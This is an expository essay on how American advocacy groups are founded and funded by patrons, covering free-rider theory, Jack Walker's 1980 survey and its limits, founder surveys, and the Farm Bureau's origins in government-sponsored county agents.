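# Advocacy groups founded by their funders, and what changes when funder and movement share people and beliefs

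## Why advocacy groups are hard to start, and what patrons change

An advocacy group is an organization that publicly presses for or against a social or political change in the name of the public interest. Andrews and Edwards (2004), in *Advocacy Organizations in the U.S. Political Process*, add that the group's goals, if achieved, must conflict with the interests or values of other people. In the United States, the money for such groups has often come before the members, contrary to the familiar picture of how they begin. A foundation, a government agency or a rich individual decides that a cause needs an organization and pays for one, and the members, if there are any, join later.

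A city with lead in its drinking water could get an advocacy group in at least two ways. Parents whose children have fallen ill might start meeting in a church hall, elect a chair and collect money for leaflets. Or, with no residents organizing, a foundation's board might decide that drinking water lacks organized advocates, hire a director, give her an office and two years' salary, and ask her to find members. Both groups might end up promoting the same bill. In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), the political scientist Jack Walker wrote that the energy behind a new group may come from below, out of popular discontent, or from above, from unions, agencies, corporations and churches that sponsor groups to further their own interests.

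For about thirty years before Walker, the leading explanations of group formation had little to say about the foundation's board.

### Disturbances and free riders

David Truman argued in *The Governmental Process* (1951) that groups form when something disrupts people's lives, such as a swing in prices, the loss of jobs or a new law. The people affected talk to each other, discover that they share an interest and, if they feel strongly enough, form an association to promote it. The new association then upsets other people, who organize in turn, and the waves of organizing continue until things settle. Teachers still use the idea, and Ulearngo's online course page *Disturbance Theory And Collective Action* illustrates it with the protests over the 2014 police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri.

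Truman was not very worried about the results. People belong to several groups at once, so a manufacturers' association that demanded an outrageous tariff would annoy its own members, who are also consumers. Politicians also know that unorganized people could organize if pushed too far, which gives even them some influence. If he was right, we need not worry much when a group is missing, because presumably nobody was upset enough to need one.

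The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it. What a lobby wins is usually a public good, which Olson defined as one that cannot feasibly be withheld from the rest of a group if anyone in it gets it. If a campaign wins clean water, a neighbour who gave nothing gets the same water as one who gave $100. A self-interested person therefore does best to let others pay, and if everyone reasons this way there is no campaign. This free-rider problem arises even when everyone agrees on the goal. Olson's favourite comparison was with the state, which has to levy taxes even though it can call on patriotism, ideology and a common culture.

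He also thought Truman's theory fit the history badly. If hardship produced organizations, Britain's big national unions should have started during the Industrial Revolution, but most date from the calmer years after 1850. He conceded that this may be partly because the law banned unions for some of the earlier period. He objected more strongly that no evidence could count against the idea of a potential group, because whenever people with a grievance failed to organize, a follower of Truman could reply that the grievance must not have been serious.

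### The arithmetic of a $50 benefit

Suppose a clean-water law would be worth $50 to each of 100,000 residents, and a campaign to pass it would cost $500,000. Together the residents would gain $5 million, ten times the cost, and splitting the cost equally would come to only $5 each.

Under the generous assumption that every dollar raised improves the odds equally, the full $500,000 makes the law certain and half of it gives an even chance. One resident's $5 then raises the odds by 1 in 100,000. Her own expected gain is $50 × 1/100,000, or a twentieth of a cent, so the campaign is asking her to give ten thousand times what she can expect to get back. Yet the same $5 brings the residents together an expected $50, ten times the size of her gift.

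The argument does not depend on the odds being proportional. If the campaign succeeds only when it reaches its target, her $5 matters only if everyone else's gifts fall short by $5 or less. The gift is worth making only if she thinks the chance of that is above one in ten.

Olson considered two ways out, but neither works in a large group. A resident might pay because she thinks that if she holds back, others will too, and the whole effort will collapse. But nobody in a large group notices one missing payment. Alternatively, the organizer might collect pledges that bind only if nearly everyone signs. Each resident would still rather let the others sign, unless the deal needs every signature. In that case, each of the 100,000 residents could block the deal and demand a bribe to sign.

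The difficulty comes mainly from the size of the group. If the same $5 million gain were split among five water companies, each would gain $1 million, so any one of them would pay the whole $500,000 alone if it had to. Olson called this a "privileged" group. With twenty companies, each would gain $250,000. None would pay alone, but each would notice if another dropped out, so they might strike a bargain. Olson called this an "intermediate" group. The residents are a "latent" group, in which no one's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone else. They also have to find each other and agree on what to do, a burden the companies mostly escape. Olson therefore expected small groups to defeat large ones quite often, even in a democracy, and he named consumers and migrant farm workers among the large groups with no organization to speak for them.

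Olson argued that the large groups that do exist either compel people to join or offer them something that non-members cannot have. He called both of these selective incentives. Unions compelled membership through the closed shop. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journal and its help in malpractice suits, and its lobbying was a by-product of those services. Walker reports that the American Association of Retired Persons and its twin, a retired teachers' group, grew from a combined membership of roughly 750,000 in 1965 to 13 million in 1979. He attributes the growth to insurance, tours and discounts rather than to the policies they advocated.

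The arithmetic does not imply that nobody will give. Olson himself accepted that some sacrifices are too small for people to weigh, and used this to explain why people who would never pay party dues still vote. A $5 cheque may be near that threshold. He also thought his theory fitted economic groups better than religious or idealistic ones, and he left the study of devotion to lost causes to psychologists. In a footnote he considered movements that expect a utopia. If the benefit is practically infinite, even a tiny share of it can be worth more than the contribution, so giving could be rational. He doubted that this was the best way to explain such movements, but the same reasoning would apply to people who believe they are averting a catastrophe.

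The larger difficulty with Olson's theory was empirical. In 1965 he could treat the few citizen lobbies as anomalies. Hojnacki, Kimball and colleagues (2012), in *Studying Organizational Advocacy and Influence*, point out that this became harder to maintain in the 1970s, as advocacy groups multiplied. These were the type of group that his theory made least likely.

### Someone has to organize

In a 1969 article, Robert Salisbury proposed an exchange theory of interest groups that treated the organizer as an entrepreneur, who puts together a bundle of benefits and sells it for the price of membership. Members stay while the benefits are worth the dues, and the organizer carries on while the dues bring in enough to make the work worthwhile. A new group can therefore fail for the same reasons as a new shop. He kept Olson's view of what motivates people. According to Sabatier's review of these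 theories, Salisbury made the entrepreneur critical but still took material self-interest to be the main motive, whereas most later scholars gave more weight to political beliefs, and some thought commitment to a group's goals was indispensable.

Olson welcomed the idea of the entrepreneur in an appendix he added in 1971. He wrote that because a large unorganized group misses out on so much, anyone who can organize it stands to gain a lot. He expected many to try and fail, and most of those who succeed to have invented a new selective incentive.

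The organizer still has to get capital from somewhere. Members of a trade association can often charge their travel to their firms and meet for years without a paid staff. A citizen group (Walker's term for an advocacy group open to anyone, whatever their occupation) usually has no such support. Its potential members are numerous and mostly strangers to one another, and Walker argued that it must begin with a fairly large staff to have much chance of reaching enough of them. Suppose the water campaign approaches 100,000 residents at $2 each, and 3 percent join at $15 a year. The organizer spends $200,000 and takes in $45,000. A business with that loss might look for an investor, but the water campaign has no profits to share. Believers may volunteer and may give more than self-interest would suggest, but the organizer still has to reach them first.

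### What a patron's money does

A patron is a person or organization that pays to start or sustain a group without being one of its dues-paying members. Foundations and wealthy individuals are the obvious examples, but government agencies, companies, unions and other associations can also be patrons.

In the water case, a foundation could pay the $500,000 itself, and the residents would get their $5 million even if none of them joined the group. If success were certain, the foundation would break even if it valued each dollar of the residents' gain at ten cents. At even odds, it would have to value each dollar at twenty cents. An organizer then has to persuade one board instead of 100,000 people. Olson's privileged group needs at least one member who finds it worthwhile to pay the whole cost, and a patron can fill that role from outside the group. Patrons can free-ride too, since each foundation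 may hope that another will pay, but there are few of them and they can talk to each other directly.

The foundation could also pay less, for example $200,000 for the first mailing, and leave the members to fund the group after that. This would be start-up funding, as distinct from maintenance funding, which keeps an existing group running. A start-up grant gets the group past its first year but doesn't change the residents' incentives. When the grant runs out, each resident still gains by letting the others pay, so the group will soon need another grant unless it has a magazine and insurance to sell or a body of committed believers.

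Walker still found the earlier theories useful. He agreed with Truman that people form more groups in times of upheaval, and he kept Olson's incentives and Salisbury's entrepreneurs. He saw patronage as another way round the free-rider problem, alongside selective benefits and coercion, and he surveyed how groups began to show how common it was. But focusing on patrons risks overlooking the organizers. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*, a 1996 article, argues that research on patrons and members had "virtually" ignored the group leader, so scholars knew little about what organizers do or why. The director in the invented city does most of the work, and she may have taken the idea to the foundation herself.

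For that reason it matters who took the initiative. A patron-founded group is one that a patron set out to create. If the parents in the church hall win a foundation grant in their second year, they gain a patron, but their group is not patron-founded. Many more groups have received outside money at the start than were founded by patrons, so figures for the two are not interchangeable.

Patronage also changes whom a group has to please. If members would rather have cheaper water than cleaner water, an organizer who depends on their dues will find out when they stop paying, but one who depends on a grant may not find out for a long time. Walker wrote that patrons are unlikely to support groups that do not share their general approach to social policy. So patrons' preferences partly determine which causes get an organization and what the organization asks for.

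### Tactics, and the word "channeling"

Much of the argument about patrons concerns tactics, which are divided into inside tactics (research, lobbying, advising officials and litigation) and outside tactics (protest, mass mobilization and public pressure). Andrews and Edwards note that political scientists often count a postcard campaign as an outside tactic, while scholars of social movements usually reserve the label for disruption, threats, violence or illegal action. A funder who is happy to pay for postcards may want nothing to do with a sit-in, so anyone who claims that money drew a movement away from outside tactics should specify which ones.

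Channeling happens when funding shifts a movement's mix of tactics or goals, usually toward moderate inside tactics. Some funders were openly trying to do this. According to Walker, foundation officials in the 1960s believed that the political system would stay stable only if the anger behind protests and riots found "legitimate organizational channels".

This raises two questions. The first is who starts advocacy groups, and in particular how often the patron has the idea as well as the money. The second is what channeling can mean when the funder was there first. If the parents picketed city hall before their grant and hired a lawyer after it, a researcher can compare their tactics before and after, though they might have hired the lawyer anyway. The foundation's group had no earlier course from which the money could have diverted it. To say that the foundation channeled the movement, one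 has to claim that the parents would have organized without the foundation's director, and would have done it differently. Showing that a funder channeled a movement by founding a group therefore takes a different kind of evidence from showing that it steered an existing one.

Shared beliefs make the question even harder. Suppose the director already preferred lobbying to picketing before she heard of the foundation. The foundation did not change her mind, but it did choose her. The main current example is AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its largest funders and many of its organizations come from the same movement, effective altruism, which formed around 2010 and uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good.

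## Walker's survey of how groups began

Political scientists had been arguing about Truman and Olson based on a few well-known cases. Walker wanted "a small number of facts about a large number of groups", so in 1980 and 1981 he mailed a questionnaire to national associations. He asked when each group began, whether anyone outside it had helped pay to start it, and where its money came from now. The common claim that patrons start most American advocacy groups comes from this survey, but the answers support a narrower claim.

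### Who answered

No reliable list of national groups existed, so Walker compared several sources and settled on Congressional Quarterly's *Washington Information Directory*. He selected the voluntary associations in it that had members and were concerned with national policy. Questionnaires reached 913 groups, and 564 returned usable answers. He gives the response rate as 64.8 percent, but 564 is 61.8 percent of 913, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The discrepancy does not affect his other results.

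Walker left unions and corporations out of his survey because membership in them is not entirely voluntary. He also excluded public interest law firms, university research centers, operating foundations, and groups that worked in only one state or city. A law firm that sues polluters on the public's behalf has no dues to fund it, so somebody else has to pay. Excluding organizations like this probably made patronage look less common than it was among advocacy organizations as a whole.

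The directory, by contrast, may have led the survey to overstate how many groups had help. It listed only groups that were visible in Washington, and a group with a grant can more easily afford to be. The replies also overstate the number if the 349 groups that sent nothing usable were mostly volunteer groups without an office.

Walker then sorted the groups by who could join. Almost 80 percent drew their members from an occupation or industry. Of these, 179 came from the profit sector (the Mortgage Bankers Association, for example), 201 from the nonprofit sector (the International Association of Fire Chiefs) and 67 from both. The remaining 117 were citizen groups, as varied as Common Cause, Young Americans for Freedom and the Veterans of Foreign Wars. He included the Veterans of Foreign Wars because it did not require its members to be veterans. His findings about citizen groups therefore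 rest on at most 117 questionnaires, and often fewer, since not every group answered every question.

### Money at the start, and money in 1980

Of the citizen groups that answered, 89 percent had received outside financial help to start, compared with 34 percent of the profit-sector groups. A narrower gap remained in the 1980 budgets.

| Type of group | Had outside aid at the start | 1980 revenue from members (dues, publications, conferences) | 1980 revenue from gifts and grants by nonmembers |
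|---|---|---|---|
| Profit sector | 34% | 89% | 3% |
| Mixed | 56% | 74% | 19% |
| Nonprofit sector | 60% | 63% | 24% |
| Citizen | 89% | 47% | 43% |

Citizen groups received 43 percent of their revenue from nonmembers: 17 percent from individuals, 13 from foundations, 9 from government and 4 from other associations. Another tenth came mostly from investments, sales and fees. These are averages of each group's percentages, so a group with a budget of $20,000 counts as much as one with $20 million. Dues were still the largest single source, at 36 percent, so free riding evidently did not stop many people from paying.

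The difference between citizen groups and trade associations is probably smaller than it looks, and Walker explains why. Big companies often subsidize their trade association through dues. In 1981 the US Chamber of Commerce charged its 215,000 members dues ranging from $100 to more than $75,000, and the companies that paid the top rate dominated its board. In the 1940s about 5 percent of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied roughly half its funds. On a questionnaire, all of this counts as money from members. Employers also pay many professionals' dues. So in both kinds of group somebody often pays far more than a proportional share, but in a citizen group the big payer is more likely not to be a member.

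Before he credited patrons, Walker checked whether citizen groups were relying on Olson's selective incentives. Only about 15 percent offered insurance, and over a third of those considered it unimportant. About 30 percent sponsored trips. Insurance commissions and services to individuals brought in about 1 percent of revenue on average. The American Association of Retired Persons was a rare exception. Citizen groups also could not pressure people to join, as some trade and professional associations could through product codes and licensing.

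That left outside money as the remaining explanation. This argument by elimination omits members who paid simply because they believed in the cause. But the aid figures are direct evidence of outside funding, and the selective-benefit figures make it hard to argue that discounts and magazines explain the citizen groups of the 1960s and 1970s.

### Which patrons paid

Walker compared groups founded before and after the end of the Second World War, a split that divided his sample almost in half. Foundations gave start-up grants to 17 percent of the citizen groups that began before 1946 and 39 percent of those that began later. The share that had help from other associations rose from 6 percent to 23 percent, which Walker attributes to associations that started new ones around civil rights, the elderly or the handicapped. The share with government start-up grants went from 9 percent to 10 percent,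 and the share with gifts from individuals stayed near two thirds.

The earlier set had only 35 citizen groups and the later one 79, so the foundation figures amount to 6 groups and 31 groups. If the two sets are treated as random samples, the 22-point rise could be anywhere from about 6 to about 39 points, so we can be fairly confident that the share rose but not of how much. Several of the largest foundations only began serious operations in the 1950s, which is some independent reason to believe in the rise.

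Walker also writes that individual gifts had been rising steadily in importance, especially for citizen groups, but his table does not show this. The share rose from 65.7 to 68.4 percent, a difference of less than one group out of 35, and in the nonprofit sector it fell from 26 to 21 percent.

Walker had stronger evidence for his claim that individuals took more risks than institutions. Of the groups in all four sectors that had ever received money from individuals, 42 percent got it at the start with no other kind of patron, and another 22 percent got it at the start alongside other patrons. The figures were 16 and 34 percent for foundations, and 13 and 17 percent for government agencies. Seventy percent of the groups with government money received it only after they were operating. Walker concluded that agencies mostly wait for a record of performance, and that wealthy individuals supply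 the venture capital.

By these percentages, individuals were the sole start-up patrons of about 107 groups, foundations of about 30, and government agencies of about 27. The foundation and government cases together make up about a tenth of the 564 groups. They are the clearest candidates for groups that one kind of institution created, though in some cases an organizer may have asked for the money.

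### "At the bidding of the patrons"

Walker's questionnaire was about money, but in the discussion he went beyond his tables and made a claim about who took the initiative in starting the groups. He wrote that some groups of the 1960s and 1970s had forced their way into politics from outside, but most were "brought into being at the bidding of the patrons themselves". He called this political mobilization from the top down.

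Walker's example was the elderly. More than half of the 46 groups in his survey that represented them had begun after 1965, the year Congress passed Medicare and the Older Americans Act. If pressure from organized old people had produced those laws, one would expect the organizations to have come first. Walker found the same sequence in education, mass transportation and environmental protection, where new groups formed after major legislation. He concluded that the usual account, in which citizens organize and the legislature responds, also had to include officials and political entrepreneurs who built support for their own ideas.

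The order of events counts against the simple pressure model, but it is weaker evidence about who had the idea for each group. A law can lead people to form groups without a sponsor, because it gives them a program to defend or a rule to fight. Walker says that business groups organized in self-defense after the new consumer and environmental laws, as Truman would have predicted. He also notes that unprecedented growth in groups for the elderly began in the late 1950s, several years before Medicare.

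Half of all the citizen groups in the survey had begun since 1960, so one would expect roughly this cluster of recent foundings among groups for the elderly even without Medicare.

Government start-up money is a further difficulty, at least for citizen groups, because only 8 of the 79 that began after 1945 reported any. Government help was more common among nonprofit occupational groups, and 31 percent of those that began in the later period had it at the start. Walker says that such groups often arose because federal officials needed regular contact with the state and local administrators who were spending federal money. This was plainly top-down mobilization, but it mobilized mostly administrators and professionals.

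The claim that most groups began at a patron's bidding is also strong. Only about 57 percent of groups in the whole survey had any outside aid at the start, so nearly all of those would have to have been a patron's idea, unless many patrons urged people to organize and then gave them no aid. Aid was presumably more common in the 1960s and 1970s than over the whole survey, so the claim might be true of that period, but the survey does not establish it.

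### From aid to initiative

In the city with lead in its water, the foundation's group would report on the questionnaire that it had outside help at the start. So might the parents from the church hall, if somebody's brother-in-law had paid for the first leaflets. Both would then be counted in the 89 percent, although the foundation created one group and had nothing to do with the other.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how many groups had institutional backers at the start. Of the 114 citizen groups in the breakdown, 37 received start-up money from foundations, 20 from other associations and 11 from government agencies. If no group had more than one of these backers, 68 groups, or 60 percent, started with an institution's money. If every group backed by an association or agency also had foundation money, the number is 37, or 32 percent. The true share could be a little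 higher, because companies, churches and unions are not listed as separate sources. An unknown number of these groups were the institution's idea.

Individual gifts are harder to interpret. Walker calls them large and refers to wealthy individuals. Some of these donors were probably rich strangers who took a chance on an unproven organizer, but others may have been the organizer's friends or relatives, or the organizer herself. A person who backs a friend's new group already knows the organizer, so she isn't taking the same kind of risk as a government bureau that backs a group with no track record. The boldness Walker measured may therefore partly reflect donors' acquaintance with organizers.

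The survey also relied on memory, and some staff in 1980 were answering for groups founded in the nineteenth century. If people tend to forget old grants, foundation money will seem to have grown even if it did not. The steady figure for individual gifts is evidence against widespread forgetting, though a rich founder may stay in a group's official history longer than a grant does. Some staff may never have known who funded their group. The Central Intelligence Agency secretly funded the National Student Association for years, and the association nearly collapsed when this came out in 1967. A mail survey would not reveal a patron like that.

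### The groups that were no longer there

The survey reached only groups that still existed in 1980, and Walker noted that this could exaggerate growth. If citizen groups disband sooner than trade associations, which he thought likely, then most citizen groups that exist in any year will be recent ones, whether or not more are forming than before. Other evidence somewhat reassured him. A study of Indian affairs in 1960 had found about 16 interest groups in the field, and a directory search in 1980 found at least 48. Growth is the safer part of his findings, and *Replacing Members with Managers* credits him with the first systematic record of it.

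The same gap affects the figures on patronage more seriously. Suppose organizers started 100 citizen groups with outside money and 100 without it, and by 1980 80 of the aided groups survived but only 10 of the others. A survey that year would show that 89 percent of groups had help at the start, when the true figure was half. These numbers are invented, and a survival ratio of eight to one is extreme. But tiny groups run by volunteers do disappear quickly, and nobody knows how many there were.

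There may also be a bias in the opposite direction, because a group that a patron created can fold when the patron loses interest, and then it too is missing from the directory. Walker's account of Students for a Democratic Society, whose staff collapsed once the United Auto Workers stopped its grants, shows how this might happen.

The records for the earlier period are especially thin. Tichenor and Harris, in *Organized Interests and American Political Development*, complain that most theories about the foundations of modern interest group politics lack systematic evidence on its origins, and they did their own research on the Progressive Era. The 35 older citizen groups in Walker's survey had all lasted at least 34 years. Without a count of the groups that formed and failed before 1945, Walker was partly comparing old survivors with young ones. If foundation-backed groups tended to die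 within a few decades, the survey would show more of them from the later period even if foundations had never changed their behavior.

Some of Walker's conclusions hold despite the missing groups, because they describe only the survivors. Citizen groups that lasted until 1980 had usually started with outside money, which was much less common among trade associations. The citizen groups still got about two fifths of their revenue from nonmembers, and they were often still in touch with the patrons who had helped them start. If aided groups survived more often, that would strengthen his point that patronage helps keep groups alive, although patrons may have picked the ones that were going to last.

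Walker's larger conclusion has less support. He held that patrons largely determine how many groups exist and of what kinds, and that without them very few groups would seek broad public goods. Testing this would require knowing what happened to organizers who looked for a patron and did not find one. Walker says that most of the groups from the civil rights and peace movements that could not secure adequate patronage had disappeared by the early 1980s, and that efforts to organize college students failed largely because they had no backer. These are reasonable examples, but he gives no count of such cases.

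### The second survey and the 1991 book

Walker repeated the survey in 1985. The archive record for the two rounds, *Activities and Maintenance Strategies of Interest Groups in the United States* (Walker, 1991), describes them as a mail census of membership associations in the 1979 and 1984 editions of the Washington directory, with additions from the *Encyclopedia of Associations*. Comparing the two rounds, which were five years apart, could in principle show which groups had dropped out in between, but it cannot identify the groups that died in the 1960s.

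Walker died in a car crash before he could finish the book that grew out of the surveys. Several collaborators, including his former student Mark Peterson, completed the manuscript (UCLA Luskin, *Peterson on Advancing Scholarship Amid Personal Loss*), and *Mobilizing Interest Groups in America* came out in 1991.

The book put less weight on patrons alone and more on a group's circumstances. According to the summary in *Resources and Agendas* (Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz 2021), a cause can become an organization if it has a natural membership to draw on or can reach patrons, and not every cause has both options. Citizen groups relied disproportionately on individual donors and foundations. How a group supports itself then affects how it engages in politics.

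The book found that groups that relied more on patronage were much more likely to use outside strategies, which may surprise anyone who expects patrons to tame their groups. This does not refute the idea of channeling, because the outside strategies may have been postcard campaigns more than sit-ins, and the finding compares different groups rather than following one group before and after a grant. But it does mean that patronage in general does not necessarily go with quiet lobbying. Trade associations, with their secure dues and friends in Congress, were the more typical insiders.

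### Asking the founders

Walker had asked organizations about money, while Nownes and Neeley (1996), in *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation*, drew on a survey of 60 founders of national public interest groups. Their *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*, published the same month, used founders' answers to test Walker's argument against Truman's and Olson's. They argued against accepting any strong version of Walker's argument, writing that many public interest groups form at the behest of patrons but most do not.

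In their account, most groups were started by an independent and rather aggressive organizer. Many founders were reacting to a particular event, so Truman's disturbances did matter, but they moved the organizer and not necessarily the people who later joined. The free-rider problem hardly arose for most new groups, because the founder and the founder's friends did the work. If five people are willing to run a campaign themselves, they don't have to persuade 100,000 residents to contribute.

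This is consistent with Walker's finding that 89 percent of groups took outside money at the start. If both results are right and apply to roughly the same groups, at least 39 percent took outside money without getting the idea from a patron, because fewer than half began at a patron's request. The founders' friends would account for much of the two thirds of groups that Walker found had received individual gifts.

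The main disagreement is about cost. Walker thought that most groups need large amounts of capital. Nownes and Neeley concluded that start-up costs are so low, and possible founders so many and varied, that almost any type of group could form at any time. They may have had different stages in mind. Naming a group, printing a letterhead and appointing oneself director costs very little, but a mailing to a national list is expensive. A group can exist in name for a year or two before a patron gives it the money to operate on that scale, and its staff might later describe that grant as start-up money.

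Nownes and Neeley also listed increased patron activity, along with wider education and affluence, among the main reasons public interest groups had multiplied, so their dispute with Walker was over the strength of his claim. They found that such groups were most likely to arise on issues that interest well-educated, affluent whites, as one would expect if founders and their friends pay to start them. Walker had observed that groups for disadvantaged people are usually short-lived when they depend on their members for money. Together, these findings suggest that patrons matter most when neither the people who would benefit nor their friends have spare money.

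A founder has reason to remember the idea for a group as her own, just as a foundation officer has reason to remember it as his, and a survey of founders includes only the founder's account. Founders of defunct groups are also harder to find than founders of surviving ones, so the missing groups are a problem here too. The sample of 60 founders is small. If 40 percent of them had said that a patron took the initiative, the margin of error would be about 12 points in either direction.

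The categories can overlap. A rich woman who has an idea for a group, pays for its first two years and runs it herself is an entrepreneur by Nownes and Neeley's description and may well be a patron by Walker's. Imig and Berry (1996) replied to the challenge in *Patrons and entrepreneurs*, in the same issue of *Political Research Quarterly*, discussing the history of public interest groups and the new findings.

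Jeffrey Berry had surveyed such groups himself two decades earlier. For *Lobbying for the People* (1977), he studied 83 national organizations with offices in Washington, including how they had begun and where their money came from. He defined a public interest group as one that seeks a collective good whose achievement will not selectively benefit its own members or activists. He had no official list, so he found the groups by reading newspapers and talking to activists, and he thought he had reached about 80 percent of those that existed. The interviews lasted an hour on average, and only two groups refused to take part.

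Berry's sample cannot settle how often patrons create groups, because of the groups he left out. According to *Grupos de interés público*, Israel Zipper's review of the book's methods, Berry disqualified some groups because they depended financially on others, and two more because government supplied over 20 percent of their budgets. A group that a patron had recently created would be quite likely to fail the first test. Almost 30 percent of the 83 groups in the sample had no real membership to depend on, and Walker's rules would have excluded them. Berry's list includes the Public Citizen Litigation Group, the kind of body Walker set aside when he left out public interest law firms. Both men's exclusions were sensible for their purposes, but they probably lowered the count of patron-founded groups.

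### Since then

No newer survey of comparable scope seems to exist, so the evidence on who started America's advocacy groups, and with whose money, still comes from mail surveys from 1980 and 1985 and a much smaller survey of founders from the 1990s. Marchetti (2021), in *The Modern Legacy of Mobilizing Interest Groups in America*, found that scholars had cited Walker's book more than 1,400 times, but that most of the references were cursory or dealt with his methods. She singled out his findings on patrons and on inside and outside lobbying for re-examination, partly because groups now mobilize people online. Online organizing could plausibly lower the cost of reaching strangers, which made patrons so important in Walker's account. Crosson and colleagues proposed a research program to continue his work with data sources that did not exist in his lifetime.

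Only informal evidence has appeared since. GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, noticed how often a funder had taken the lead in creating a major nonprofit. As a quick check, it skimmed the Wikipedia pages of ten well-known American think tanks. In five cases (Brookings, Cato, Demos, Heritage and Roosevelt), a funder seemed to have played a major part in the founding, because the think tank began as a foundation, a foundation conceived it or a philanthropist was among the founders. Ten web pages are weak evidence, and GiveWell did not claim that its list was comprehensive. But most think tanks have no members, so Walker's survey would have missed them, and GiveWell's count concerns who took the initiative, not merely who gave money.

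It also leaves out failures, as does every other study here. A reader who had worked at the J.M. Kaplan Fund, a foundation, commented that the list of disappointments was at least as long as the list of successes. The post's author replied that this was probably true.

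## How a patron starts a group

Founding a group takes months or years, although in the survey figures it is a single event with one originator. The patron and the person who will run the group divide the decisions between them. They can do this in many ways, so this section goes through the steps one at a time, starting with the foundation in the city with lead in its water.

A patron's board first decides that something is missing. For example, it may have paid for studies of lead poisoning and noticed that nobody takes the results to the city council. The patron has the most control at this point, because how it describes the gap shapes the group that would fill it. A board that sees a shortage of lobbyists for new pipes will start a different organization from one that sees a shortage of organized tenants.

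The board then looks for a director. Candidates have some bargaining power, since the foundation's staff can't easily run a campaign themselves, and a candidate with other offers may insist on choosing her own employees and tactics. The foundation might pay her $50,000 to spend six months talking to residents and officials and writing a plan, which she knows the foundation will read.

Next, lawyers incorporate the group. Its first board matters more than the paperwork, because the board can dismiss the director. A group without members has no one to elect a board, so the patron and the director usually pick it together. They also choose a tax category. In the United States, a 501(c)(3) organization can take tax-deductible gifts but may lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. The group can postpone most of this by operating as a project of an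 existing charity.

The patron sets the amount, length and conditions of the first large grant, and the director decides how to use the money within them. Two years of unrestricted funds give her far more freedom than a grant tied to a list of activities. Both then look for other funders, the patron to share the cost and the director to avoid depending on one board's goodwill. Tax law is another reason to find them, because a charity that gets nearly all its money from one private source can lose its status as a public charity and fall under the stricter rules for private foundations.

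Real patrons skip steps or take them out of order, and sometimes several patrons take different steps.

### The Farm Bureau and its county agents

The American Farm Bureau Federation, later the country's largest general farm organization, grew out of an office that a chamber of commerce, a railroad and a government department opened together. *A History of Agricultural Extension Work in the United States, 1785-1923* (True, 1928) describes these origins in detail. Alfred True ran the federal office that supervised extension work until 1923, and critics had accused that office of favoring the Farm Bureau. He had good reason to play down the federal office's part in creating the organization, so his evidence that it played one carries some weight.

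In the summer of 1910 Byers Gitchell, secretary of the chamber of commerce in Binghamton, New York, began to argue that the chamber should help farmers cooperate as businessmen did. George Cullen, traffic manager of the Delaware, Lackawanna & Western Railroad, liked the idea and planned a demonstration farm along the line. When he consulted the Department of Agriculture in Washington, an official there suggested a county agent instead, a trained adviser who would live in the district and visit farmers, as the department's agents already did in the South. The chamber, the railroad and the department agreed to share the cost. John Barron, a graduate of the state agricultural college who had grown up on a farm, opened the "farm bureau" in the chamber's offices on March 20, 1911.

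Local businessmen had seen the need for the bureau and a federal official had planned it, but no farmers' association backed it yet. Barron made most of the practical decisions. He toured the district with a horse and buggy, appointed community leaders and arranged demonstrations of pruning and liming. The farmers were indifferent at first, because "they felt that something was being done for them" in which they had little part. They also suspected that the railroad and the merchants wanted more food to carry and sell, while the farmers themselves were concerned about the price. Barron belonged to the Grange, an older farmers' society, and True thinks this helped save the project, although most farmers merely tolerated him.

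In October 1913 a county meeting formed a farm improvement association. A year later, 20 farmers voted that the association should take over the bureau from the chamber. By 1916 it had only 125 members.

Other counties followed the same pattern with different sponsors. When Chemung County's bureau opened in 1912, the railroad, the local chamber and the department each contributed $1,200, and the grain trade's Crop Improvement Committee in Chicago added $1,000. The total was $4,600, with no recorded contribution from farmers. The agent worked largely on his own because no local or state organization was responsible for the bureau. In Herkimer County, the Chicago committee offered $1,000 for two years if there was a local organization to receive it, so residents formed one with annual dues of 50 cents. Julius Rosenwald, the head of Sears, Roebuck, had promised $1,000 to each of 100 counties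 that organized and hired an agent.

The department soon became the main patron. Officials saw that farmers would object to agents controlled by commercial interests, and in August 1912 Congress provided about $161,000 for publicly run demonstration work. The Smith-Lever Act of 1914 then gave the system regular federal money. By that time officials had procedures for building an association around an agent. New York's state leader of county agents circulated a model constitution that specified who should sit on the executive committee. W. A. Lloyd, of the federal extension office, advised that farmers should organize before the agent arrived, and that townspeople could join but should not hold office. He wrote that the agent needed farmers behind him "not so much for their financial support as for their moral support".

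### Why an agency wants a constituency

Lloyd's remark explains much about why agencies start groups. An agency that gives advice needs people to receive it. *The Farm Bureau*, a history of the organization in Iowa, says the early associations were started to help agents reach farmers more effectively. An agency also needs people to defend its budget. True records that when the farm bureaus took up legislation, they at first worked mainly for state extension laws and generous federal appropriations for extension.

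War strengthened the first motive. According to Tichenor and Harris, David Truman thought wartime planning led the federal government to promote new organizations that could simplify its work. This fits Iowa, where extension staff joined a wartime campaign to create farm bureaus and all 99 counties had one by July 1918. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Alabama Farmers Federation* adds a more political motive, tracing that state's farm bureau to a call from the department to strengthen farmers' voice against business, railroads and labor.

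The reference works agree that the agents did much of the organizing. EBSCO's *American Farm Bureau Federation (AFBF)* calls them the main impetus for the new county units, and New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Georgia Farm Bureau* reports that agents frequently organized the bureaus in that state. In 1920 C. B. Smith, a senior extension official, told extension workers that the county farm bureau was "practically a public institution, developed at the direct suggestion of agents of Government". Rival farm groups were already complaining to Congress that the department favored the Farm Bureau, and the remark would have confirmed their suspicions.

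The national federation began differently from the county units. In 1917 the extension office drafted a constitution for a national farm bureau. Under it, the bureau's executive committee would write the program together with the department's director of extension. State federations were forming at the time. Extension officials prompted some of them to meet, as in New York and West Virginia, while in Illinois Herman Danforth took the initiative and became the state association's first president. In February 1919 the president of the New York federation invited representatives of 12 states to Ithaca, and in November about 500 delegates and visitors met in Chicago.

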